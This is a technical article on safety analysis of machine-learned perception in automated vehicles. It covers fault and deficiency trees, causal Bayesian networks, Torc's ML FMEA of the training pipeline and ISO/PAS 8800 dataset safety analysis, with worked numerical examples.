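Engineers need a model of how conditions such as fog, darkness and dense traffic combine to make a system fail, so that they can decide what to change when its detector misses too much. Marc Zeller at Siemens added such conditions to the fault tree. A group from Bosch, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering replaced the tree with a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables with arrows from cause to effect and a probability table for each variable.

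### Fault trees with deficiencies

Zeller starts from component fault trees, a modular kind of fault tree dating from 2003. Each component has its own tree, and engineers connect the trees the way the components are connected. Höfig and colleagues used this technique when they copied the subtree of one redundant channel to represent another. In *PANORover*, Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck explain that component fault trees can express exactly what ordinary fault trees can, so the benefit is better organisation.

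Zeller then adds deficiencies and mitigation measures to the tree and calls the result a component fault and deficiency tree. A deficiency is a functional insufficiency combined with its triggering conditions, and it can go in the tree where a broken part would go. For the camera network, "poor at recognising people under umbrellas" and "someone with an umbrella appears at dusk" become a single event. Neither would work well as an event by itself, because the insufficiency is always present and the umbrella is harmless if the network can recognise the person under it.

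The examples in this table are invented.

| Element | Meaning | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input failure mode | A failure that arrives from another component | The camera delivers no picture |
| Basic event | A failure that starts inside the component | A memory fault corrupts the weights |
| Deficiency | An insufficiency with its triggering conditions | The network misses dark clothing in poor light |
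| Mitigation measure | A safeguard against a failure or deficiency | A check for pictures that are too dark |
| Gate | The logic that connects the events | Either of two causes is enough (OR) |
| Output failure mode | A failure that the next component receives | A person is present and the detector reports nobody |

### The toy rover

Zeller tried the method on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle. A person drives it by remote control, but the rover brakes or slows down when it detects an obstacle, whatever the driver commands. Ultrasonic sensors measure distances, and YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, detects pedestrians in the camera images. Sensor fusion software combines their outputs, and a planner selects a response. An earlier version, which Zeller and colleagues described in 2021, measured distance with six infrared sensors.

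The analysis covers two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller drew the rover's architecture in the modelling tool Capella, attached a tree to each component from the motors back to the sensors, and looked for the cut sets that lead to each hazard.

The cut sets below are a simplified illustration, not Zeller's own. Suppose the rover stops if either the camera network or the ultrasonic sensor reports an obstacle. Five events can contribute to a collision with a person:

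- C: the camera delivers no picture
- N: the network misses dark clothing in poor light (a deficiency)
- U: the ultrasonic sensor breaks
- S: soft clothing returns too weak an echo (a deficiency)
- M: the motor controller ignores the command to stop

Collision = ((C OR N) AND (U OR S)) OR M

The minimal cut sets are {C, U}, {C, S}, {N, U}, {N, S} and {M}. A fault tree limited to broken parts would contain only {C, U} and {M}, and an engineer might conclude that two sensors must break before the rover overlooks someone. In {N, S}, nothing has broken, but a person in a thick dark coat is standing in poor light. The sets {C, S} and {N, U} each combine a broken part with a deficiency. They are the best argument for a joint tree, because a hardware team working under ISO 26262 and a SOTIF team working under ISO 21448 could each analyse its own half correctly and still miss them.

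The second hazard, an unintended stop, shows the drawback of the fusion rule. It occurs if the network mistakes a poster for a person (P) or the ultrasonic sensor picks up a stray echo (E), so {P} and {E} are each enough. If the designers instead required both sensors to agree, an unintended stop would need {P, E}, but C, N, U and S would each be enough to cause a collision.

A mitigation measure makes a cut set longer. If the rover slows to walking pace whenever the picture is too dark, the deficiency N leads to a collision only if this measure also fails (K), so {N, S} becomes {N, S, K}. Zeller uses cut sets to find where measures are missing and to give reviewers a starting point.

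Zeller concludes from the case study that the method is feasible. Different experts could write the trees for their own components, at different levels of detail, and reuse them in later projects. These are plausible benefits for a company with many products. But the evidence comes from one toy vehicle, analysed by the method's inventor, who did not compare the method with separate analyses for faults and insufficiencies.

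### What the merged event hides

Zeller lists several open points, beginning with whether an insufficiency and its triggering condition should always be merged. Zeller thinks separate elements would be more suitable in some cases.

The rover illustration contains such a case. N and S are separate events in the tree, but the same coat can trigger both. Suppose each deficiency affects 1 person in 100. An analyst who multiplies the two probabilities expects both sensors to miss 1 person in 10,000. If the coats that are hard to see also absorb sound, the true figure is close to 1 in 100. The analyst would see the connection if "thick dark coat" were a separate event feeding both sensors, but merging the coat into N and S hides it.

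Zeller also warns that different driving situations can lead to different hazards with different underlying deficiencies. An analyst can add more top events to cover them, but this complicates the model.

The largest gap was that deficiencies had no probabilities. Zeller suggested Bayesian networks as a possible solution. Without probabilities, the tree can show that {N, S} exists, but not whether it happens once a day or once in the life of a fleet.

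### Three ways to get a number

Published failure rates are a poor substitute. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, searched for usable figures and found that an earlier fault tree of an automated car had taken its radar failure probability from a 1954 publication. Its lidar and camera values came from a source that described them as arbitrary.

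Their own estimate for a perception system isn't much better. Another group's pedestrian detector, which combined lidar and camera, had been 99.16% accurate over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds. Richter and colleagues converted this into a failure rate:

λ = −ln(0.9916) / 0.0742 hours ≈ 0.114 per hour

This formula treats 99.16% as the probability of no failure in 267 seconds. If it is instead the share of correct frames, 67 frames were wrong. Even if all 67 count as a single failure, one failure in 267 seconds is more than 13 per hour, over a hundred times the published figure. Richter and colleagues present their figure as an upper bound because they expect professional equipment to do better, but a team that put it into a fault tree would greatly underestimate how often this detector fails.

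A team can also work in the opposite direction and use the tree to decide how often the network may fail. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a sign-detecting network in an emergency braking system. Its fault tree contains a basic event for insufficient performance of the learned component, with a probability budget like those of the other events. The budget is a target, and developers still have to show that the network meets it. The analysis also assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for the sign, which leaves out a class of triggering conditions.

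Zeller's later work on trains uses measured performance. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, describes a German project on driverless regional trains, whose perception system has to detect people and heavy obstacles on the track. The project equates the probability of failure on demand with

1 − recall = 1 − TP / (TP + FN)

where TP is the number of obstacles detected and FN the number missed. The target is 1%, which the project considers about as good as a human driver. Failure on demand suits trains because they rarely meet an obstacle, so a rate per hour would mostly count hours in which there was nothing to detect.

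In 2023, Zeller presented this project's obstacle detector as an application for deficiency trees. The 2025 keynote bases the safety case on five pillars, from development processes to monitoring in operation, and does not mention the trees. Recall is a single number for the whole detector over a chosen set of scenarios, so it does not provide a probability for each deficiency. A team needs the rates under each condition, and a model of how the conditions depend on one another, to find out how much dense traffic or poor light contributes.

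### Seeing a bright picture and making one

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model. It starts with a small example, a camera-based detector that misses 5.5% of objects. The misses depend on the weather and on the object's brightness (luminance). The weather also affects luminance, since scenes are usually brighter in sunshine than in snow.

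The invented probabilities are simple enough to work through. The sun shines 60% of the time, rain falls 30% of the time and snow 10%. In bright conditions, the detector misses 4% of objects in sunshine, 8% in rain and 10.5% in snow. An engineer who picks out the bright pictures from a dataset finds that 82.5% of them were taken in sunshine, 15% in rain and 2.5% in snow. Their miss rate is

P(miss | bright) = 0.825 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.025 × 0.105 = 4.8%

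That is better than the average of 5.5%, so bright pictures seem to help. But brightening a picture does not stop the snow. To predict the effect of making every picture bright, the engineer has to keep the weather as it was:

P(miss | do(bright)) = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 5.9%

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation "do" to mark an intervention, in which somebody sets a variable instead of observing it. In the graph, an intervention on luminance removes the arrow from weather to luminance, because the weather no longer determines it. Weather is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes one look more or less harmful to the other than it is.

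The same calculation for all three levels, from the tables in the paper's appendix, gives a different winner in each column:

| Luminance | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Gansch and colleagues compare two software measures that adjust the brightness of each picture before detection. An engineer who relies on the observed rates shifts pictures towards high brightness, and the overall miss rate rises from 5.5% to 5.66%. An engineer who relies on the intervention darkens 40% of the bright pictures to medium and brightens 10% of the dark ones, and the rate falls to 5.39%. The difference between the two measures is small, at 27 missed objects in 10,000, but the first causes more misses than leaving the pictures unadjusted.

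The example assumes that adjusting a picture in software has the same effect as changing the light in the scene. A camera records little detail in deep shadow, and brightening the picture afterwards also amplifies the noise. A team would have to test the measure even if its graph were right.

### Two sensors, drawn as a tree and as a network

The main example is a perception system with two different sensors, each with its own detection software. Sensor 1 has trouble with small or largely hidden objects, and Sensor 2 has trouble with distant objects in dense traffic. Fusion software reports an object if either sensor detects it, so the system fails mainly when both miss it. The failure mode is a false negative for a single object. The model does not represent how long the miss lasts, which the braking tree was built to capture.

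Gansch and colleagues first draw a fault tree in the style Zeller proposed. Their published values correspond to this logic:

miss = (small OR largely occluded) AND (dense traffic AND distant) AND both insufficiencies active

Of all objects, 20% are small, 10% are largely occluded, 40% are in dense traffic and 30% are distant. The published values also imply that both insufficiencies are active with a probability of 0.0035. If all the events are independent, the probability of a miss is

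P(T) = (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.3) × 0.0035 = 0.28 × 0.12 × 0.0035 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

The causal Bayesian network describes the same system with three changes. First, dense traffic and object size have arrows to occlusion, because other vehicles hide objects and small objects are easier to hide. Second, the conditions can have more than two states, so an object can be largely, partly or not at all occluded. Third, the gates are imperfect. Sensor 2 misses 6.4% of distant objects in dense traffic, but also misses between 0.24% and 0.8% of objects in every other combination of traffic and distance.

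Gansch and colleagues argue that the separate events for active insufficiencies are only a device for expressing probabilities in a tree, and move them into the sensors' tables. Zeller does the opposite and includes the triggering condition in the deficiency. The network includes the insufficiency in a miss rate and keeps the condition explicit, so one traffic variable can affect both sensors. But miss rates don't explain why sensor 2 is poor in dense traffic, and neither model includes the causes in that sensor's training data.

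The tables give a total miss rate of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the tree, although both use the same overall frequencies for the four conditions.

### Which condition matters most?

Engineers use importance measures to rank the events in a fault tree. Gansch and colleagues compare two of them. Birnbaum importance gives the change in the probability of the top event T for a small change in the probability of an event N:

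Birnbaum = ∂P(T) / ∂P(N)

For independent events, it equals P(T | N) − P(T | not N). Risk reduction worth gives the factor by which the top event would become rarer if N never happened:

RRW = P(T) / P(T | not N)

Both are easy to check on the tree. For distant objects, the Birnbaum importance is 0.28 × 0.4 × 0.0035 = 3.92 × 10⁻⁴. If there were no small objects, only the 10% that are largely occluded would affect sensor 1, instead of 28%, so the risk reduction worth of small objects is 0.28/0.10 = 2.8.

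| Condition | Birnbaum, tree (× 10⁻⁴) | Birnbaum, network (× 10⁻⁴) | RRW, tree | RRW, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Largely occluded | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | ∞ | 3.59 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | ∞ | 2.31 |

The infinite values come from the tree's perfect gates, which let sensor 2 fail only if the traffic is dense and the object distant. Without dense traffic, neither sensor 2 nor the whole system ever fails in the tree. In the network, sensor 2 still misses some objects in light traffic, so removing dense traffic reduces misses by 72%, a factor of 3.59. This is the largest gain in the table, but a team that believed the tree would expect no misses at all.

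The condition with the highest Birnbaum importance changes from distance to occlusion. Most of this change arises because the tree assumes independent events and so cannot represent the link between occlusion and dense traffic. In the network's tables, 62% of largely occluded objects are in dense traffic, compared with 40% of all objects. When occlusion makes sensor 1 likely to miss, sensor 2 is therefore also more likely to miss, and the system fails mainly when both do.

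However, the higher value for occlusion doesn't mean that engineers should work on occlusion first. Birnbaum importance in the network compares objects observed to be occluded with objects observed not to be, so it includes misses that dense traffic causes through sensor 2. Making an object largely occluded without changing the traffic would raise the miss probability by about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is half of the 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ in the table and the lowest value among the four conditions.

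Gansch and colleagues warn about this and propose causal versions of the measures. The relative causal effect is the miss rate when a condition is imposed, divided by the miss rate when it is excluded. It is 7.46 for dense traffic, 5.36 for distant objects, 3.50 for small ones and 2.41 for heavy occlusion. The most important condition for the same system therefore depends on the measure. It is distance in the tree, occlusion in the network when conditions are observed, and dense traffic when they are imposed. A design change is an intervention, so the last ranking is the most useful for choosing what to fix.

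For judging a particular measure, such as mounting a sensor higher to see over other cars, they adapt the risk reduction worth:

interventional RRW = P(T) / P(T | do(condition in its harmless state))

If every object were completely unobstructed, misses would fall by 60% (a factor of 2.49) according to the ordinary formula, but by 49% (a factor of 1.97) according to the interventional formula. A team that used the ordinary formula to justify the higher mounting would overstate the reduction in misses.

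The network can also replace cut sets, though less exactly. The analyst sets two conditions at once and compares the probability of a miss with its value when both are in their harmless state. The worst pair is dense traffic and heavy occlusion, which makes a miss 32 times as likely because it weakens both sensors. A small, largely occluded object makes a miss less than ten times as likely, because both conditions act on sensor 1, leaving sensor 2 able to detect the object.

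Finally, an analyst can trace the effect of one condition along separate paths. Dense traffic harms sensor 2 directly and sensor 1 through occlusion. The direct path alone accounts for 82% of the total effect and the path through occlusion for 2%. The rest arises when both sensors get worse together. In this system, improving sensor 2's software for dense traffic would help far more than reducing the occlusion that traffic causes.

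### If an arrow is missing

All these results come from constructed data. Gansch and colleagues describe the example as close to a possible real application, but no such perception system exists. They had experts draw the graph rather than learning the arrows from data, because experts can argue about what causes what. They recommend filling in the tables from data, because people are poor at estimating probabilities.

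The results then depend on the experts including the right variables and arrows. If they had left the weather out of the luminance example, the formula for an intervention would give the same answer as observation, 4.8% for bright pictures. The team would then choose the measure that raises the miss rate to 5.66%, and a flawed causal analysis would support that choice. In the two-sensor example, leaving out the arrow from traffic to occlusion would lower occlusion's Birnbaum importance from 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ and the calculated miss rate by about 5%.

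Omitting a common cause of both sensors' errors could do much more damage. The graph has no arrow between the two sensors, so it treats their misses as independent once the traffic, distance, size and occlusion are known. Suppose the experts forgot heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time and makes each sensor miss half of all objects (invented figures). Rain alone would then add about 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻³ to the miss rate, more than twelve times the rate the network predicts. The factor 0.95 is the chance that the fusion software fails when both sensors miss. The network treats events as independent only where the experts drew no connection, which is a weaker assumption than a fault tree's independence between every pair of basic events, but nobody can check it by looking at the graph.

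### Lidar data from the road

Bosch had already tried simpler networks on real data. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, used data from a car with four lidars on its roof, driven mostly on motorways near Stuttgart. A neural network detected the surrounding vehicles. Two lidar experts drew a graph with seven variables. In the graph, weather affected the road surface and the light, which both affected reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (an object partly outside the field of view) then affected missed detections.

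The researchers divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and filled in the tables for each cell by counting how often the detector missed a vehicle under each condition. The detector missed vehicles less often when they were close to the car and more often when they were largely hidden. Some cells had no misses among fully visible vehicles while neighbouring cells had fairly high miss rates, and the experts asked for more data there.

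As a check, Adee and colleagues predicted misses from one condition at a time and were right in 72% to 76% of cases. Whether this is good depends on the overall miss rate. If the detector found three quarters of the vehicles, always predicting a detection would be right 75% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about whether this check used the test data or the training data. One analysis, which the paper calls causal, is observational, since it calculated how often heavy occlusion was present when a miss occurred. Gansch and colleagues later classed this work, along with BMW's framework by Werling and colleagues, as using a causal graph only for questions of correlation.

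The experts' graph had no variable for traffic. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a way to find such omissions. They filled in the tables from 80% of the data and searched the remaining 20% for scenes with unusually many outcomes to which the network assigned a low probability. This flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for experts to examine one by one.

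For the misses, the experts looked at 62 flagged scenes and could suggest a new condition in 33 of them. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. They also found cars carried on a trailer, and eight scenes in which the ground-truth label was wrong. For conditions that already had labels, the researchers changed the graph and counted the flagged scenes again. A lower count meant that the new graph fitted the data better.

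| Change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Motorway or city affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

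Traffic density was therefore a confounder that two specialists had overlooked. Until they added it, any estimate of the harm from occlusion would have included some of the harm from traffic. The 2025 example has the same two arrows, one from traffic to occlusion and one from traffic to a sensor's misses.

This is the best evidence that the approach can help with a real learned component, since it found a triggering condition that experts had missed, without anyone having to look through thousands of scenes. The evidence is still limited. A better fit shows that traffic density helps predict misses, not that it causes them, and the paper acknowledges that a third, unknown variable could cause both. The city result is inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from city streets, where pedestrians are most common. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the dataset size as about twenty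 thousand.) Searching for unusual scenes also can't reveal a condition that never occurred during the recordings.

In the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), written with Bosch, Adee criticizes teams for generally treating a safety analysis as a document they write once, even though traffic and surroundings keep changing. Adee proposes repeating the cycle of building a graph with experts, applying data to it and searching for surprises.

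Gansch and colleagues plan to validate their method on a real system, using simulated data as an intermediate step. They would then use algorithms to learn or check parts of the graph. In the NVIDIA trial by Priyadershi and colleagues, the fitted causal graph left out fog and rain, which is a reason for caution about using algorithms this way. That trial concerned a driving model's path, not a pair of sensors, so the 2025 interventional measures still need their own test.

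Such a test will need a lot of data. In the two-sensor example, both sensors miss the same object about 19 times in 100,000, and only those cases show how the fusion software behaves when both fail. A simulator would make these cases easier to collect. It would also let engineers intervene directly, by changing the traffic while keeping every object's size and distance the same, and compare the measured miss rate with the one the network predicts.

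## A process FMEA of the training pipeline: Torc's ML FMEA

A detector may perform poorly in dense traffic because of how the developers chose, labelled and used the training data, which Burton also places at the start of the causal chain. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) look for such causes by analysing the machine learning (ML) training process instead of the network. Five of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and Seifert works at the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

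Their method is a process FMEA, which factories use to analyze production steps. In a car plant, a row might record that a worker tightens a wheel bolt too little, that the wheel can come loose, and that a torque wrench with an alarm would prevent the undertightening. Schmitt and colleagues treat data collection, training and testing as the production steps and the trained network as the product. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the transcript of an online presentation, Schmitt reasons that a quality process should produce a quality model.

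A process FMEA divides a network's training into steps, each with people, tools and records that engineers can inspect. It therefore doesn't require them to divide the network itself into parts with separate functions, a problem that stopped the earlier methods. ISO/IEC TR 5469 had already listed an FMEA "at the process level", and an annex to ISO 21448 had described the need to analyse the offline training process, but Schmitt and colleagues found little guidance on how to do either.

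Unlike a factory, which repeats each step thousands of times and can count its defects, a team may write only one data request for a whole project. This makes the scores in the table harder to interpret.

### Eleven steps from data request to feedback

The paper divides the work into eleven steps and lists 37 potential failures, each with at least one mitigation. The table gives one failure for each step.

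| Step | Potential failure | Mitigation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request omits data that the network needs | Define the problem clearly and match the request to it |
| 2. Collect data | The recordings do not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
| 3. Ingest data | The imported data are incomplete | Automate the import |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt files reach training | Check every file against a fixed format |
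| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Use standard cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The network fits its training images but not new ones (overfitting) | Cross-validation: train and test on several different splits of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Poor settings weaken the network | Search the possible settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | A single metric hides weaknesses | Use several metrics |
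| 9. Deploy model | Nobody notices that performance is falling | Keep logs and set alerts |
| 10. Validate model | The test set does not represent real driving | Test in the real world |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts as conditions change | Monitor for drift |

Most of these entries would apply to any machine learning project. The paper is more specific where it draws on experience with vehicles. For example, the clocks of a camera and a lidar may be out of sync. If they differ by 50 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in that time, so a pedestrian's position in the lidar data may not match the camera image. Dirt on a lens can distort recordings, and a firmware update can change a sensor's data format mid-project. Schmitt and colleagues suggest comparing sensors with one another and with earlier recordings to catch such problems before training.

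They also advise against letting a network continue to learn after deployment, because its behaviour could then change in ways nobody has tested. This requires extra rounds of training and testing, but the network in the car remains the one that the team analysed.

### The template and its guidewords

The method comes with an open-source template, a partly filled-in table. Most of its columns appear in any process FMEA: the effect on the vehicle or customer, the three scores, the risk priority number, guidewords, recommended actions and an owner. The other four columns have new headings and ready-made entries.

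| Ordinary process FMEA | ML FMEA |
|---|---|
| Process step | Machine learning pipeline step |
| Potential failure mode | Potential failure mode of the ML model of interest |
| Potential cause | Potential ML pipeline causes |
| Current controls | Current ML pipeline best practice or process control |

The paper pairs the causes column with the ordinary effects column, probably by mistake, since the template has a separate column for effects.

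A team using the template still has to add the effects and scores for its own vehicle. The template keeps the older risk priority number, but the team can look up the action priority instead.

The paper explains three rows in detail, all from step 5:

| Guideword | Failure mode | Cause | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases | Standardise data cleaning |
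| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Wrong normalisation or scaling can distort relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering can weaken the model | Document transformations |

Normalisation puts inputs on a common scale, for example by converting pixel brightness from 0–255 to 0–1. Feature engineering calculates useful inputs from raw data, such as a car's acceleration from its speed. Feature engineering matters less for a camera network, which learns its own features from the pixels, so a team working on pedestrian detection may need to replace the third row.

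The failure mode is the same in all three rows, so the guidewords mainly distinguish the causes, whereas each guideword in the York tables for lane keeping described a different error in the car's perception of the road. The ML FMEA entry also doesn't match its column heading, since "insufficient data preprocessing" is a failure of the process, not of the model. A team could avoid this mismatch by recording the process failure as the failure mode and listing the network's wrong output, such as a missed pedestrian, among the effects.

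Schmitt and colleagues noticed that the failures across all the steps fall into data issues, model limitations and deployment limitations. The researchers planned to study whether these categories would work as guidewords. The categories are broad, but a team could at least use them to decide which specialists to invite to the analysis.

### From a data request to a missed pedestrian

In this invented example, the developers of a camera network request 200,000 street images from six cities, in dry and wet weather, but do not specify the time of day. According to Torc, a separate team usually collects the data. Here, that team drives during office hours, so only 1% of its images are taken in the dark.

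Several later steps could catch the omission, but none does. In step 4, the software checks the file format and finds every image intact. In step 10, the developers use test images from the same recordings, so only 1% of these images show night scenes too. Suppose that the network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and that day and night images contain the same average number of pedestrians per image. The measured miss rate is then 1.19%, so close to the daytime rate that the team approves the network. If a car encounters 30% of its pedestrians in the dark, the network will miss 6.7% of all the pedestrians it encounters, more than five times the measured rate.

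A process FMEA could have revealed the problem before anyone recorded an image:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 1. Collect data requests |
| Guideword | Missing |
| Failure mode | The request omits night scenes |
| Cause | The request form has no field for time of day |
| Effect on the network | It is poor at recognising people in the dark |
| Effect on the car | It misses a pedestrian at night and brakes late or not at all |
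| Severity (S) | 10 |
| Current control | One developer reviews the request |
| Occurrence (O) | 6 |
| Detection (D) | 8, because the test set has the same gap |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 |
| Recommended action | Add time of day to the form, count images by condition in step 4, and report night misses separately in step 10 |
| Owner | Head of data collection |

Severity stays at 10 because missing a pedestrian is as dangerous as before. If the new form lowers occurrence to 3 and the two new checks lower detection to 3, the risk priority number falls to 90. The action priority then drops from High to Low, as it did for the brake pressure sensor with the better seal.

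The severity score is the easiest to justify. Schmitt explained at the Torc event that severity scores come from the FMEA of the whole system, while occurrence scores feed into it. So the team still needs a hazard analysis of the vehicle. But nearly any failure in the pipeline could lead to an undetected pedestrian, so most rows would get a severity of 10, and their ranking would depend on the other two scores.

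The occurrence rating of 6 is ambiguous because it could refer to how often a data request omits an important condition, how often the car meets a pedestrian in the dark, or how often the network misses such a pedestrian. These frequencies differ less in a factory, where a faulty production cycle usually makes one faulty part, than in training, where one faulty request can cause thousands of misses or none.

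Seifert suggested at the event that a team could start from a hardware target, such as ten failures per billion hours, and calculate how many of its images must be correct. This would need a formula linking image errors to dangerous failures on the road, and the presenters did not offer one.

Even with doubtful scores, the rows can help a team avoid the wrong remedy. Pennar, a co-author, had seen SOTIF analyses whose remedy was to improve the training data. He pointed out that the data might be adequate and the real cause might be a systematic error in the annotations, the labels used to teach the network what each image contains. The network that misses people at night might do so because the developers didn't request dark images, the import software lost them, or the annotators overlooked people in the shadows.

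A mitigation can also create a new cause of failure. The paper recommends automatic checks for outliers in step 4, which could discard the few night images because they look unlike the rest. Driving more hours at night would fix the missing request, but the same checks could remove many of the new images. An analyst who follows the images through each step has a good chance of noticing this.

Schmitt and colleagues also recommend using the template after a network fails in the field, working back from the failure to find a step that the team didn't control well enough, and then updating the table. This resembles the backward analysis that starts from a failed test, except that the template gives the team a list of places to look.

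### Mitigations in the wrong rows

Several of the paper's mitigations do not match their failures. In some cases, another mitigation from the same step fits better:

| Step | Failure | Mitigation in the paper | Better match from the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest data | Delays leave the network with outdated data | Check data quality | Automate the import |
| Preprocess data | Wrong normalisation | Automate feature engineering | Document transformations |
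| Preprocess data | Inadequate feature engineering | Document transformations | Automate feature engineering |
| Train model | Wrong choice of algorithm | Tune the settings automatically | None |
| Train model | Poor parameter configuration | Monitor the training | Tune the settings automatically |

The pattern suggests that Schmitt and colleagues put some entries in the wrong order. This matters because they recommend the template as a checklist. A team could automate its feature engineering, tick off the normalisation row and still train on wrongly scaled images.

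Schmitt and colleagues give better advice on avoiding the wrong choice of algorithm in their conference slides, where they recommend understanding the problem, documenting the characteristics of the data, and comparing several models in the same training pipeline. The paper also lists automated deployment as the remedy for inadequate computing hardware, which is puzzling because automated deployment does not add memory. At the Torc event, Schmitt explained that the remedy is an automatic check, before release, that a network developed on large cloud computers will fit on the vehicle's processor.

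The 2025 paper does not apply the method to a real network. It calls for a proof of concept as future work, and by June 2025 Torc had been working on one for several months. The paper still concludes that the method can address "many if not all" of the activities in the most widely followed standards for autonomous vehicles. That claim is too strong for an untested method, and it fits poorly with the paper's own advice to use ML FMEA as one part of a larger safety case. The paper supports the more modest conclusion that the method gives developers and safety assessors a shared list of things to check.

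### The 2026 version

The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues), appeared in April 2026. Its public abstract describes two new steps, new scoring criteria and a mapping to five standards and technical documents.

A "Step Zero" now covers problem definition and hazard analysis for the whole system. In 2025, developers defined the problem as part of the data request, so a mistake in the definition could easily carry over into the request. Now a team can first write down that the car will drive at night and that missing a pedestrian could be fatal, then check the data request against both.

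The new "Step 5" covers the construction of ground truth (the labels that developers treat as correct) or reward signals (scores that a system learns to increase by trial and error). The 2025 pipeline had no labelling step and mentioned label cleaning only briefly, as an example from healthcare, although annotation errors were Pennar's main example of a cause that other analyses overlook. The new step gives these errors a place in the table and extends the method to systems that learn from rewards instead of labelled images.

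The new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection are meant to resolve ambiguities that arose when teams applied the traditional scores to machine learning. The abstract does not give the scales, so a team cannot tell from it which meaning of occurrence to use for the missing night scenes.

The mapping covers ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. It could save work for a company that has to show an assessor which document each table supports. It shows only that a table addresses a requirement, so the assessor still has to judge whether the entries are good enough.

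Schmitt and colleagues illustrate the new steps with applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, which the first paper lacked. In the abstract, they call the method "proven" but don't give the number of failures found, a comparison with a team that worked without the method, or a change in any network's error rate. The applications can show that engineers are able to fill in the table, but a study would have to measure a network before and after the team acted on the table to show that it makes the network safer.

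### The dataset safety analysis of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 has its own analysis of causes in data, the dataset safety analysis in clause 11.4.3. According to ISO's table of contents, that clause is about six pages long, as long as the whole clause on the safety analysis of AI systems. The most detailed public account is Qualcomm's *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which describes how a team would carry out the analysis.

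The team analyses the dataset when it writes the requirements, when it designs the dataset, and when it collects and labels the data. At each stage, it looks for ways the dataset could lack a property that safety depends on. ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine such properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

Two of them, completeness and independence, apply directly to the camera network. A dataset is complete if it covers the conditions in which the system will operate, and the Qualcomm paper gives missing night scenes as an example of incompleteness. Datasets are independent if information does not leak from one to another. A team violates independence by splitting neighbouring frames of one video between the training and test sets, because the network is then tested on scenes nearly identical to ones it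 was trained on.

The two analyses would find the missing night data in different ways. An ML FMEA team examines the data request and asks what could be missing from it. A team following the ISO approach starts from the operating conditions, sees that they include darkness, and writes a matching requirement for the dataset. The ISO approach is better at finding omissions if the list of conditions is complete. The ML FMEA also covers training, tuning and deployment, which the ISO standard covers in clauses separate from its dataset analysis.

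For dataset analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend HAZOP and STPA in the early stages, when a team can still change what it collects. They recommend fault trees and process FMEA for designing, collecting and labelling the data. They advise combining all four methods, which would be a lot of work for one dataset.

The worked case study shows how hard it is to turn the properties into good requirements. One sample requirement is a set of at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, which is a useful check on the labelling process. But 10,000 annotated images taken at noon would pass. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that the number is adequate for the operating conditions, but the requirement does not mention darkness.

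Another sample requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. This limit is sensible if annotators cannot reliably label pedestrians who are more hidden than that, but it could exclude a child whose head alone shows above a parked car. The team would then need a separate requirement for such cases or another way to protect the child.

The case study also adds simulated images to the test data, showing shadows that the network might mistake for obstacles. These images can reveal a weakness, but the network will not improve unless the developers also change its training or design. A requirement that at least 20% of labelled pedestrians appear in darkness, in both the training data and the test data, would address the night gap more directly. Developers would have to find the right percentage by experiment.

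### Does the missing data cause the misses?

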